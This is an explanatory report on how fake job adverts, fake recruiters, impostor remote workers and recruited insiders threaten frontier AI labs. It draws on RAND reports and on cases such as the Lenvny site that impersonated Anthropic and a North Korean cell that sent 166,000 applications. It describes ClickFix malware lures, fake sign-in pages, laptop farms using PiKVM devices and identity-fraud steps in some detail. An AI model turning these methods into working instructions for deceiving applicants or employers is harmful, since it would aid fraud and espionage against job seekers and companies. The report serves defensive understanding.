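# Hiring and recruitment as routes of attack on frontier AI labs

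## How a job gives access to an AI lab

Hiring routinely gives strangers access to a company. An employer opens the files applicants send, talks to them, and eventually gives a few of them a laptop, some accounts and a place in the building. An attacker can exploit each of these steps. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), are attractive targets because they hold things that governments, competitors and criminals would pay a great deal for. Some attackers pose as employers to reach people who work in AI, and others apply for jobs.

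Most of the public evidence about such attacks comes from organisations other than frontier labs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), collects examples of spying through people from places such as the FBI, the US Navy, an Israeli research institute and the phone maker Motorola, but none from an AI lab. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most operations by well-funded states never become public. The shortage of known cases at labs is therefore only weak evidence that few occur, though it is not evidence that many do.

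### What a lab holds, and who wants it

The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND's report focuses on weights because so much of the expense of building a model goes into producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. A thief who has the weights can also ignore the developer's safeguards and monitoring. But the weights fill terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing a copy that large as it leaves.

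Training methods have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance. Someone who steals a method can apply it to every later model, though only with the chips, data and engineers to do so. A method may also be very short. Participants in a workshop held for the report said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party. Hiring also involves a lot of conversation, so methods could leak there too.

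Neither RAND report covers product plans or customer data, but these probably appeal to more kinds of thief, because exploiting them doesn't require a data centre. A competitor can act on a release date, and a criminal can sell or ransom the documents that businesses send to a model. Labs also hold models that the public cannot yet use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and that labs keep some versions without the usual safety filters. An employee with access to such a model could do harm without stealing anything, by misusing it or by tampering with the training of the next one.

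Those who want these things range from single disgruntled employees to intelligence services. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI experts consulted for it consistently described states actively targeting American AI capabilities. Three of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI labs, so their sense of urgency calls for some caution. But the second RAND report describes a similar concern. Its 20 experts in AI and security repeatedly named human intelligence (getting at secrets through people instead of machines) as the threat that worried them most, though this is their judgement and not a count of incidents.

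### The stages of hiring

Anyone can read a lab's job adverts without revealing anything about themselves, and learn which teams the lab is building, what software they use, where they are based and often what they will work on next. They can also copy the wording and logo for a false vacancy. In the next stage, sourcing, recruiters search professional networks and write to promising people, many of whom work for rival labs. These people have already made their employer, speciality and career history public. The recruiters' messages reveal their names, their addresses and the way they phrase an approach, which is most of what an impostor needs.

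During screening, applicants send a CV, contact details and references, and a recruiter opens their files on a company computer, which exposes that computer to attack. The lab also exposes its selection criteria, because an attacker who sends in many different CVs can see which ones get a reply. Knowing these criteria may help the attacker elsewhere too. RAND notes that many organisations filter candidates by similar criteria, so a state that has prepared an agent for one employer needs only small adjustments for the next.

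Both sides reveal a lot in an interview. The candidate reveals their face, voice and level of knowledge, while the interviewers reveal who they are and, through their questions, what problems their team is working on. Intelligence officers call it elicitation when someone draws out secrets through innocent-seeming conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable to it, because their field values open discussion and because they may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. A fake candidate can ask about the team's methods, and a fake interviewer can ask a real candidate to describe a hard problem from their current job.

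A candidate interviewed on the premises can also see what is on the screens and whiteboards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers working for the researchers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and almost half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered offices in general, and a lab that escorts its visitors should do better.

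A coding test mostly puts the candidate's computer at risk, because the candidate often downloads and runs a stranger's code to do the exercise. If the code contains malware and the candidate is using a work laptop, the attacker has reached the candidate's current employer. A genuine lab risks much less by giving the test, perhaps revealing its questions and a hint about its tools. A fake candidate risks revealing a lack of skill, unless another person or an AI system does the work.

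For the background check, the candidate supplies the most sensitive papers, such as identity documents and a history of addresses. Employers often pass these to an outside screening firm, whose security then matters as much as the lab's own. Vetting files are themselves a target for spies. RAND's list of attacks includes the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to reach tens of millions of records from the application form for security clearances. Commercial checks are far shallower than clearance investigations and, according to Gekker and colleagues, typically cover only criminal records and past employment.

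Once the laptop and accounts arrive, a new hire is an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises. A remote worker has to provide a delivery address, a bank account and a network connection, any of which may reveal a false identity. Some impostors therefore use a laptop farm, a house or office where a helper keeps employers' laptops running so that workers abroad appear to be local. An attacker hired by a lab can reach whatever the new account can open. RAND advises keeping model weights on servers and off laptops at all but the lowest level of security. Lisa Thiergart said in an undated talk, *Security*, that researchers at AI labs sometimes still had weights on their own machines, though she expected the practice to decline.

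A dishonest new employee is harder to detect in the first weeks. Colleagues expect a newcomer to read a lot of documentation, join many chat channels and ask basic questions about how things work. Software that looks for unusual behaviour has no record yet of what is usual for that person. The newcomer's logins and downloads do leave a record, but it helps the lab only if somebody examines it.

Contractors and suppliers can bypass much of this sequence, because another company does the hiring and the lab sees only the result. Labs rely on cloud providers, code and chat hosts, consultants and cleaners. RAND's report describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office and installed keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A state may go further and create the supplier. RAND cites a press account of the Stuxnet operation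 against Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers in AI to use front companies too, along with sham research collaborations and false acquisition talks.

### Four routes

An attacker can avoid the lab's recruiters by targeting job seekers instead. A fake recruiter poses as a recruiter or employer to infect a job seeker's computer, deceive the person or question them. What the attacker gains depends on where the victim currently works. The most useful victim is a lab employee who is quietly looking for another job, because that person has a reason to hide the exchange from the lab, including anything that seemed odd.

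The second route is to get hired under a false identity, which remote work has made practical for these "fake remote workers". Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who obtained IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Such a worker may want only the salary, but the accounts that come with the job are just as useful for theft, and the employer cannot tell from the outside which the worker intends.

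A spy can take a job under their real name. In what RAND calls candidate placement, a state employs and trains someone, then helps that person become a strong applicant for a sensitive role. The agent's degree and references are real. This method is slow and expensive, but RAND judges it much more effective than opportunistic recruitment at securing reliable, extensive access. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute for Biological Research, who passed information on weapons research to the Soviet Union.

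The last route is to recruit someone the lab already employs. According to RAND, the recruiter need not reveal an identity or a purpose and can choose a story to suit the listener, so the common picture of a stranger with a suitcase of money, whom most employees would report, is badly wrong. An employee who believes AI progress is too fast may hear from someone who claims to be trying to slow it down. Another may be paid to try out a new product. Such approaches can also lead to extortion, in which the recruiter asks for one small improper favour, such as a copy of a file, then explains how serious it was and threatens to report it. Recruiters often begin with an attractive business or academic proposal, which makes recruitment by spies look much like recruitment by employers.

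### Placed and recruited insiders

A placed insider takes a job in order to steal, spy or sabotage. A recruited insider is an honest hire whom an outsider later persuades, pays or pressures to do so. Both may end up copying the same files, but different defences could stop them, because only the placed insider already has that intention when hired.

Vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and ties before they get a job or access, can expose a placed insider before the first day. It can reveal a false identity if the lab carefully compares the face, the documents and the address, but it is much less likely to catch a trained agent who applies under a real name. Vetting at hiring can't detect a recruited insider, because the recruitment happens after the person is hired. Later measures can help, including insider-risk monitoring (watching what staff do with data, systems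 and premises), fresh checks when someone gains more access, and a way for employees to report an odd approach without fear for their jobs.

Gekker and colleagues want labs to adopt parts of the government clearance process, which checks for debts, foreign contacts and other signs that someone might give in to bribery or blackmail. This vetting is meant to predict who could be recruited, so it would offer some protection against both sorts of insider. But it flags people who have done nothing wrong, most of whom will presumably never betray anyone. Delaney and colleagues think that even the best personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly difficult to catch.

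Compartmentalisation gives each person access only to the secrets their work requires. This limits the damage from both placed and recruited insiders, even when the lab does not know who they are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main structural defence against planted operatives, whom they consider hard to detect. But it slows research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts in the study disagreed sharply over whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity.

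### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale, SL1 to SL5, that rates a lab's protection of its model weights by the strongest attacker it can withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs and SL2 most professional opportunists, but neither level accounts for insiders. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most routine operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 and SL5 differ mainly in the attacker's resources. The outside attacker at SL3 is roughly ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, while at SL5 it is a thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a government's legal powers. The defences increase from two independent layers of security at SL3 to eight at SL5, where the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use.

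In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. People in the field now use RAND's five-level scale as common vocabulary and treat SL5 as a goal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the five levels to training methods. Gekker and colleagues describe a RAND task force of labs, government experts and academics that is writing specifications for SL5. They expect that reaching SL5 will take five years or more.

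Insiders do not fit neatly on this scale. A resentful researcher who acts alone is an SL3 threat. If an intelligence service directs the same researcher, supplying tools and advice and perhaps threatening their relatives, the lab faces an SL4 or SL5 attacker who already has authorized access. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders.

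## The fake Anthropic job site of November 2025

In November 2025 a recruitment website was advertising dozens of nonexistent jobs at Anthropic. The last step of the application tried to get candidates to infect their own computers. Validin, the security firm that found the site, attributes it to North Korea (DPRK) in *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025). Without needing to break into Anthropic, the operators used its name and branding, along with those of at least eight other companies, most of them in cryptocurrency. The site is good evidence that attackers expect a frontier lab's name to attract the people they want, but much weaker evidence of attacks on a lab's own employees, because nobody has shown that any of them applied.

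### From advert to infection

The site was called Lenvny and claimed to sell an AI interview tool to companies that were hiring. Its design imitated Lever, a real recruiting platform with tens of thousands of customers, according to CNN's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (2025). Many companies take applications through an outside platform, so candidates expect to leave the employer's website when they click on a vacancy, and an unfamiliar address doesn't look strange.

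Lenvny had a full public front page with award badges, invented customer quotes, the logos of well-known technology companies and a chart comparing it with real products. Most earlier sites of this kind showed casual visitors almost nothing, perhaps a login box or an invitation-only notice. Lenvny's visitors could also browse a jobs board with a page for each company. The Anthropic page listed jobs in business development, product management, research and finance, and CNN highlighted an advert for a product manager working on Claude. The titles and descriptions resembled ordinary American job adverts, and some of the drop-down menus worked.

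Every vacancy led to the same form, which asked for a name, email address, phone number, location, LinkedIn profile and current employer. It then requested a CV, claiming that AI would read the file and fill in the rest. Validin found no sign that this feature worked, but the claim gave people a reason to upload a real CV. The form also asked for links to a portfolio and to GitHub. An applicant who gave up at this stage had already given the operators their employer, skills and contact details.

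The final task was to record a one- or two-minute video explaining an interest in the job, a common request from employers. When the applicant pressed the record button, an error message appeared with instructions for fixing the fault. Only visitors who had arrived with a valid invitation code got this far. The campaign's operators usually make first contact through a LinkedIn message, so they probably chose their targets before those people saw the site. A security researcher who came across the page without a code could click through it without encountering any malware.

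Security firms call the trick in the error message ClickFix. A web page reports a fault that doesn't exist and persuades the user to run the "repair" by hand. On Lenvny, the page secretly replaced whatever text the applicant copied with the attackers' command. Its opening words looked like a routine Microsoft driver update, but it downloaded and ran a script from the attackers' server. The site had separate versions for Windows and Macs. ClickFix needs no flaw in the browser or operating system because the user runs the command. Validin's analysis of the infection ends with the downloaded script, a type that attackers often use to keep access to a machine and download more malware.

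The order of the steps probably helped, because by the time the fault appeared, applicants had picked a job they wanted, typed out their history and prepared something to say on camera. They still had to open a command window and paste text into it. A software engineer does that many times a day, but a candidate for a finance job might well wonder why a webcam needed it. The listings covered more kinds of applicants than the trick was likely to fool.

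Candidates are safer starting at the employer's own careers page and following its links, ignoring any link in a message. Someone who looked for the Claude job that way would not have found it. Validin advises candidates to distrust a recruiter who sends them to an unfamiliar standalone site, saying that legitimate companies rarely if ever hold interviews or tests away from their own web address. That advice is too simple, because genuine recruiting platforms such as Lever host applications for other companies.

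### The link to North Korea

Validin found the site with software that searches the web for distinctive fragments of code and text, using rules based on traces that North Korean operators left on earlier sites. Contagious Interview, a long-running campaign that security firms attribute to North Korea, had already used the same sequence of a LinkedIn message, an interview, a video answer, a broken webcam and malware. Several of the impersonated companies had also appeared repeatedly in that campaign. Validin adds that the site fits patterns described by researchers at the French firm Sekoia and at Cisco.

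This argument relies on resemblance, some of which a copycat could reproduce, since ordinary criminals also use ClickFix. Validin published no payment trail or captured server that tied this site to North Korea. But the firm knew these operators unusually well. SentinelLABS's *Contagious Interview*, written in partnership with Validin, describes North Korean hackers using Validin's own service between March and June 2025 to look up what the security industry knew. SentinelLABS attributed that activity to North Korea with high confidence. Governments have since blamed North Korea for the wider campaign, so the attribution of Lenvny is probably right, though it rests mainly on one company's judgement.

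The site has no confirmed victims. Kenneth Kinion, Validin's chief executive, told CNN that he knew of nobody who had fallen for it. But his team had discovered it that same week, so there had been little time for victims to notice or come forward. SentinelLABS counted more than 230 victims of similar operations in the first three months of 2025 and thought the true number was probably much higher.

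### Why a job seeker is worth attacking

An attacker who sends malware to a company has to get past its email filters and security team, but a job seeker deals with the attacker alone, often in the evening and on a private account, and hopes the exchange will go well. Kinion told CNN that candidates who think they are taking a normal test are "far more likely to run whatever the interviewer sends them".

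Technical candidates are especially exposed because they are used to running a stranger's code in a coding test. Programmers also tend to have more permission than other staff to install software and change settings on their computers, so malware that runs there can do more from the outset. Remote hiring is common in AI, so candidates may not find it odd that they never meet the interviewer in person.

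A candidate who does the test on a lab's laptop gives the attacker a way into that lab. Validin lists model weights, training code, the systems that run models, and unreleased features among the things an attacker might gain from AI staff. Weights are the least likely of these to be on a laptop, because they are large and RAND advises keeping them on servers. A laptop is more likely to hold source code, internal documents and chat messages, and it may also hold login sessions that are still open. An intruder can use an open session to enter the company's systems as the employee, without the password. How far they get depends on how tightly the lab limits that employee's access.

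Kinion also thinks that candidates who are hiding a job search are less likely to report an attack. They are especially reluctant to tell their employer's security team, who may be the only people able to recognise the attack.

Many careful people would use their own computer for a job application, which removes the direct route to the employer but can still benefit the attacker. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign, which investigators uncovered in April 2026, where hackers kept their access to victims' personal devices in the hope that the victims would later get jobs at other technology firms. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft. Unlike a placed or recruited insider, such a new hire is honest and doesn't know they are bringing in an intruder, so a check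 on their identity and history would find nothing wrong. Issuing a new laptop on the first day helps, provided the person never signs in to a work account from the old one.

The personal details can also help operatives get remote jobs under false identities. Greig reports that other North Korean operatives used identity documents stolen from victims to get jobs. Validin suspected that the uploaded CVs might help the operators write their own.

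### From Operation Dream Job to the campaigns of 2026

North Korea's hackers have posed as employers for years, for two different purposes. The older campaign, Operation Dream Job, targets employers through their staff. Lazarus, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government, runs it. TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* describes the usual method. The attackers invent a company, often in software, defence or aerospace, with a website, a LinkedIn page and made-up employees. They offer a target an excellent salary, hold several interviews, and at some point send a malicious PDF or ask the candidate to run a program as a skills test. The malware gives them a way into the systems of the candidate's current employer.

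Greig traces similar campaigns against the defence industry back to 2020, and they soon reached other sectors. Google warned in 2022 that fake recruiters claiming to be from Disney, Google and Oracle had sent malicious emails to 250 people at ten news organisations, domain registrars, web hosts and software vendors. These employers' systems give access to many other people's systems or readers, which suggests that the attackers chose them for more than money.

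Contagious Interview, a North Korean campaign aimed at job hunters, came to light in 2023. TechRadar's *North Korean hackers are posing as job interviewers* reported that Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it at the same time as another North Korean campaign aimed at employers. In Contagious Interview, hackers used fake social media profiles to interest software developers in a job, then got them to download and run files during the interview. They often aimed to steal from the developers directly, and people who build cryptocurrency products were attractive targets because they tend to own cryptocurrency.

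The interviews have since become more convincing. A journalist who investigates online deception took one and described it in Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam*. Two men on a video call asked about the journalist's background and explained that a live coding exercise would follow. The exercise code contained a hidden program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The hackers had paid freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh to hold the interviews, and the freelancers apparently did not know who they were working for. They had scripts, a shared chat system and coaching on how to appear professional, but their boss never showed a face or spoke on the phone.

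Indicator had stronger evidence of North Korean involvement than a resemblance between websites. Google's threat researchers found overlaps with a North Korean group they already tracked, and the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs examined two of the wallets involved. The case also undermines the common-sense advice that candidates should insist on seeing a real person before running any code, because the recruiters were real people who sincerely believed they were recruiting. One clue was that they interviewed a journalist with no engineering experience for an engineering job.

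In August 2026 the security firm Check Point reported a new wave of Dream Job attacks. This time the attackers advertised jobs at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and at a company called Enveil, and their fake sites appeared at the top of Google's search results. Some victims received a doctored PDF viewer that worked normally until it opened a file containing a hidden marker, then loaded a program that gave the attackers control of the computer. The attackers could also use a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not patch until 11 August. TechRadar lists defence, aerospace and aviation organisations among the targets, with confirmed activity in France, Germany, Brazil and India. In at least one case the attackers took over a Western European organisation and used it to send convincing messages to further targets. *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from the European Union's cybersecurity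 service CERT-EU, lists the operation under espionage.

In September 2026 the FBI, the US Defense Department and agencies in Japan, Australia and Germany published a joint warning about the hacking group Contagious Interview, which they call WaterPlum. Greig reports that the group infected at least 30,000 devices in some 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026 and stole more than $10.5 million from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. The average of around $1,500 a wallet looks like mass theft from ordinary developers. The warning describes the main targets as web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists. *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026) quotes the agencies as writing that the hackers often impersonate AI companies, and Lenvny's use of Anthropic was one example of this.

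The governments also named an office behind the campaign, the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which answers to the ruling party's Central Committee. They had evidence that a private firm scanning the web could not get. Japanese police had dismantled a laptop farm in Japan for the first time. Japan's National Police Agency (2026) credits the findings to its own investigators, local police forces and information from companies. The agencies found that WaterPlum's hackers and North Korea's fake remote workers had used the same internet addresses to reach laptop farms and to apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the hackers also did paid web development. Some of the same people are therefore behind both fraudulent adverts and fraudulent applicants, which companies tend to treat as separate problems.

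Other groups use the method too. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*, reported in June that UNK_DeadDrop, a likely North Korean group, was sending developers fake coding assignments, also to steal cryptocurrency. Money appears to be the main goal of most of these operations. But a group that infects thousands of programmers to steal their savings may find that a few have access to something much more valuable, and North Korea's espionage hackers already know how to use a job offer to reach a target's employer.

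### Real recruiters' names, and passwords instead of malware

Another wave of fake job offers in 2026 used the names of more than 30 brands, including OpenAI, Netflix, Coca-Cola, Adobe and FIFA, according to Cluley (2026), in *Invited to a "job interview" with Netflix or OpenAI?*. The emails offered marketing jobs and appeared to come from the companies' recruiters. Will Thomas, a researcher at the security firm Team Cymru, identified the websites behind them. The senders addressed recipients by name and chose people who worked in the right field. They signed as real recruiters at the companies and used those recruiters' photographs, probably taken from LinkedIn.

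The emails led to a page that looked like an ordinary calendar for booking an interview and asked the visitor to sign in with Google. The sign-in window was an imitation drawn inside the page, and anything typed into it went to the attackers. Intel 471's *Operation Fake KickOff* (2026) examined the code and found that the page refused addresses from Gmail, Yahoo, Outlook and other personal services, showing a false error until the visitor entered a work address. While the victim waited, an attacker tried the stolen password on the real Google. If Google asked for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a text message or an app, the fake page asked the victim for it too. Some of these pages ended by showing a confirmed appointment, so the victim might suspect nothing.

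The site's code rejects personal email addresses, which is the best clue to its purpose. Intel 471 thinks the impersonated brands are very unlikely to be the final targets, and that the attackers want access to the companies where the candidates already work. A job seeker at a lab would interest a spy for the same reason. López (2025), in *Jobseekers exploited in fake recruiter phishing campaigns*, had found the same filter seven months earlier on pages that stole Google passwords. That investigation, for the login company Okta, also found a fake recruitment page for Meta's AI division, though it targeted Facebook logins rather than work accounts. The kits López studied only stored passwords, while the newer operation can also capture security codes as they arrive. Intel 471 sees a strong overlap between the two operations, so the same people may have added this ability.

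Estimates of the scale of these scams differ because researchers count different things. Malwarebytes' *Fake Netflix, Coca-Cola, and FIFA job scams target marketers* (2026) cites at least 34 web domains, Intel 471 found 232 domains impersonating 52 organisations, and Okta earlier counted over 400 across several related campaigns. ThaiCERT's *CTM360 Finds More Than 3,000 Recruitment Phishing URLs Using Browser-in-the-Browser Technique* counts individual web addresses, and a single domain can have many. It also explains that the attackers can switch to a new brand by changing little more than the company's name, the recruiter, the background and the slogan, while the booking page stays the same. Impersonating OpenAI therefore took almost no effort and is not a sign of special interest in AI. About half of the domains that Intel 471 found imitated two staffing agencies, Robert Half and Aquent.

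Nobody has publicly tied this campaign to a government, and its targeting of marketing staff suggests ordinary crime. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Help Wanted* (2025) describes a separate group of criminals in Vietnam who used fake job adverts to target people in digital advertising, aiming to hijack their employers' advertising accounts. The people behind the 2026 emails may have wanted something similar. If a marketing employee at a lab had fallen for one, the attackers would probably have found launch plans and release dates, which a competitor or a stock trader could use, but few research secrets.

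This attack is also easier to stop than the one on Lenvny. A password manager will not fill in a Google password on a page that doesn't belong to Google. Passkeys and physical security keys check the website's address before they respond, so the victim has no code to pass on, and both Intel 471 and López recommend them. A candidate can also try to drag the sign-in window off the edge of the page, which only works if the window is real. None of these measures would have protected an applicant who pasted Lenvny's instruction into a command window.

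### Have attackers sent job offers to lab staff?

Hackers have targeted the staff of a frontier lab. In May 2024 Proofpoint, an email security firm, reported in *Artificial Sweetener* that someone had sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently linked to a single leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The sender claimed to have problems with an AI tool and asked the recipient to help or to forward the questions to technical staff. The attached file installed SugarGh0st, a program for controlling a computer remotely. That October OpenAI disclosed in *Influence and Cyber Operations* that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent similar messages to its employees. The group posed as a ChatGPT user needing support and attached a file that supposedly described the errors. OpenAI said its defences had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes.

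Both lures were requests for help, not job offers. A support request suits an attacker who wants to reach people at work, because answering users is part of the job and a file of error messages is a natural attachment. But employers filter email sent to work addresses, and OpenAI's filters stopped these messages. The group had also written to employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters do not cover. Recruiters normally use personal addresses or LinkedIn, so an attacker who has learned that emails to work addresses are blocked would have good reason to try a job offer next.

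The job-offer campaigns of 2025 and 2026 described here used the labs' names without their consent, but none has a publicly identified victim at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The evidence for such attacks on lab staff is therefore indirect. Attackers have targeted lab employees by other means, and they have used job offers successfully against defence firms and cryptocurrency companies. Someone has probably tried job offers on lab staff too, but this is an inference.

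Proof may also take a long time to emerge. A lab's security team cannot see a conversation on an employee's private LinkedIn account, and the employee has little reason to mention it. Some approaches leave even less evidence, such as a paid interview in which the expert only talks. With malware, police might at least seize a server or a laptop farm and find a list of victims and the employers they entered in the form.

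## A North Korean cell that sent 166,000 job applications

North Korea also uses the hiring process from the applicant's side, by answering genuine job adverts. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025), a study for the login company Okta, reports that for at least five years the country has sent thousands of people to neighbouring countries to get jobs in richer ones under false identities. Sanctions block most of North Korea's legal ways to earn foreign currency, and programmers' salaries are a useful substitute. Many of these fake remote workers do the job they are paid for, at least for a while.

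The fullest public account of how North Korean cells operate covers a group of about 22 people, whom the American security firm Nisos watched for several months in 2025. Nisos (2026) counted at least 166,893 applications from the group to US companies between December 2024 and September 2025, leading to at least 76 job offers. Nobody has publicly linked the group to a frontier lab, so any conclusions about labs are inferred from how other companies hired.

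### How Nisos watched the cell

In June 2025 someone applied to Nisos for a remote job as an AI architect. The firm found another CV under the same name, with the same university and similar past employers but a different home town. Nisos worked with law enforcement and used the operative as an unwitting source for months, as it recounts in *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*.

This led Nisos to a laptop farm in Florida and to the cell's messages on Discord, a chat service. The cell had an administrator, a manager, team leads and operatives, each of whom ran one to four invented job seekers. A shared dashboard recorded applications, interviews and offers.

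Nisos learned much more about how the group looked for work than about who its members were. They went by three-letter initials, wrote only in English and talked on Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp. Nisos has high confidence that they worked for North Korea, because their tools, payments and habits match those of earlier cases. It has only moderate confidence about where they were located. At least three mentioned a place called Tarak, which Nisos, in *People, Process, Personas*, takes to be Taraksan, a thinly populated area in North Korea, while others worked from elsewhere.

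The totals may also be inflated. They probably come from the cell's own dashboard, and operatives had a reason to exaggerate because team leads pushed them for volume. Chat messages are weak evidence of what an operative did on an employer's network after being hired. Nisos sells services that detect such workers, so it benefits when employers worry about them.

### From a bought identity to a salary

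The cell built its false identities from real people's details. Operatives bought identity packages and accounts from brokers, one of them on Telegram, for $20 to $200 each. They checked that the Social Security number was valid and looked the person up in public records, much as an employer's screening firm would, then opened a new email address and LinkedIn profile in their name. They also fraudulently obtained driving licences through state websites, had them posted to helpers in the United States, and digitally altered the photograph to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test. Operatives gave references for one another's false identities. An ordinary background check therefore found a real person with a clean record and a good reference from a former employer.

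Team leads decided which jobs to pursue, and software wrote a CV to match each advert. More than 70 per cent of the jobs were in software engineering, development or data. The cell avoided cybersecurity roles, where colleagues might have become suspicious. In some interviews, operatives appeared on camera while AI tools suggested answers. In others, an American appeared on camera while the operative supplied the technical answers remotely.

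The cell called these American helpers "natives". It found them on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often choosing people short of money, and offered half the salary for a full role or $300 for taking a drug test. Natives also ran the laptop farms. Many used a PiKVM, a small device that plugs into a computer's video and USB ports and lets someone see the screen and type remotely. The laptop detects it as an ordinary monitor and keyboard, so the operative doesn't need to install remote-control software and can use the device even before Windows starts.

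In *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, Huntress traced a laptop's path to a suspected laptop farm. An outside IT provider prepared the machine for a financial services company on 24 July 2026, and it seems to have reached the new employee three days later. Early on 31 July it connected to a travel router for several hours, perhaps because someone was moving it again. Later that day it joined a home Wi-Fi network called "Pickle_Rick". Just over four hours after that, someone plugged in a PiKVM, and within 15 minutes the laptop had switched to a wired connection, after which it never used Wi-Fi again. The new employee then tested the sound and microphone, and a few days later, just before a Zoom meeting, checked the laptop's public IP address.

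American courts have punished some of the people who run laptop farms. In July 2025 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, Chapman kept laptops at home for workers who used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American businesses over about three years. Agents removed more than 90 laptops from the house, and Chapman had shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The scheme brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea. The judge ordered Chapman to forfeit about $285,000 and pay a further $176,850.

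Most farms are probably much smaller. In June 2025 the FBI searched 21 known or suspected farms in 14 states and seized just over 130 laptops, about six per site, HR Dive reported. Helpers can also come from outside the U.S. Prosecutors in Florida charged two North Koreans and three alleged facilitators, two Americans and a Mexican, over one scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two North Korean nationals and three facilitators indicted*.

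Once the cell had secured a job, it handled the work in one of three ways. A native could be the employee while an operative did the work for half the pay. An operative could be the employee and do the work, or could deal with the employer and pass the work to an outside contractor. Rubrik (2026), a data security company that produced a podcast about the case, describes a chief executive who learned from Nisos that an employee was a North Korean operative, then found that the person had vanished. A developer in India then demanded $10,000 in back pay for building the company's entire app. Such an employer has given its source code to someone it has never interviewed and whom the cell may hardly know.

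Operatives also held several jobs at once. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, published in August 2026, describes one who kept the email and chat accounts of "Patrick", an employee of an AI company, open on screen while being interviewed elsewhere as "Michael Brown". Operatives often seem to have put interviews ahead of their existing jobs. One manager praised an operative's coding but complained about missed meetings.

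The wages go first to American bank accounts in false names and then through helpers, shell companies and front companies that launder money. The cell paid its natives in cryptocurrency. According to Kim and Reddy's *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine* (2026), which draws on the experiences of former workers, the programme has earned millions for North Korea's nuclear ambitions.

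### The arithmetic of 76 offers

| | Applications | Interviews | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | 166,893 | 21,645 | 76 |
| Per operative | 7,586 | 984 | 3.5 |
| Per offer | about 2,200 | about 285 | 1 |

About 13 per cent of the applications led to an interview, but only one interview in 285 led to an offer. That means about 0.05 per cent of applications, or one in 2,200, ended in an offer. Nisos gives this share as 0.35 per cent, but that is the share of interviews that led to an offer.

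The workload is heavy but believable, at nearly 40 applications and five interviews per operative every working day for nine months. Recorded Future saw operatives in another group, or possibly part of the same one, apply for 60 or more jobs in a day. Rubrik's account puts 160,000 applications between June and September, which would more than double the pace. That account retells a podcast, so it is a weaker source than Nisos's own reports, which spread the applications over the full nine months.

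The method is profitable even at this success rate. Chapman's scheme earned an average of about $55,000 from each business it deceived. If each of the cell's 76 offers had earned as much, the total would be $4.2 million, or about $190,000 per operative and $25 per application. The true figure is certainly lower, because some offers never became jobs and many jobs were short. Rubrik describes a Discord channel that announced a member had got a "dream job" and, days later, that the same person had lost it. But software writes each application for almost nothing, so even a few dollars per application would be a good return.

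The 13 per cent interview rate is higher than many honest applicants get, so reading CVs did little to keep these people out. Interviews filtered out far more of them, but nobody knows how often the interviewer suspected fraud and how often the candidate was just not good enough. If an employer rejects impostors mostly for weak answers, it will hire the ones who answer well.

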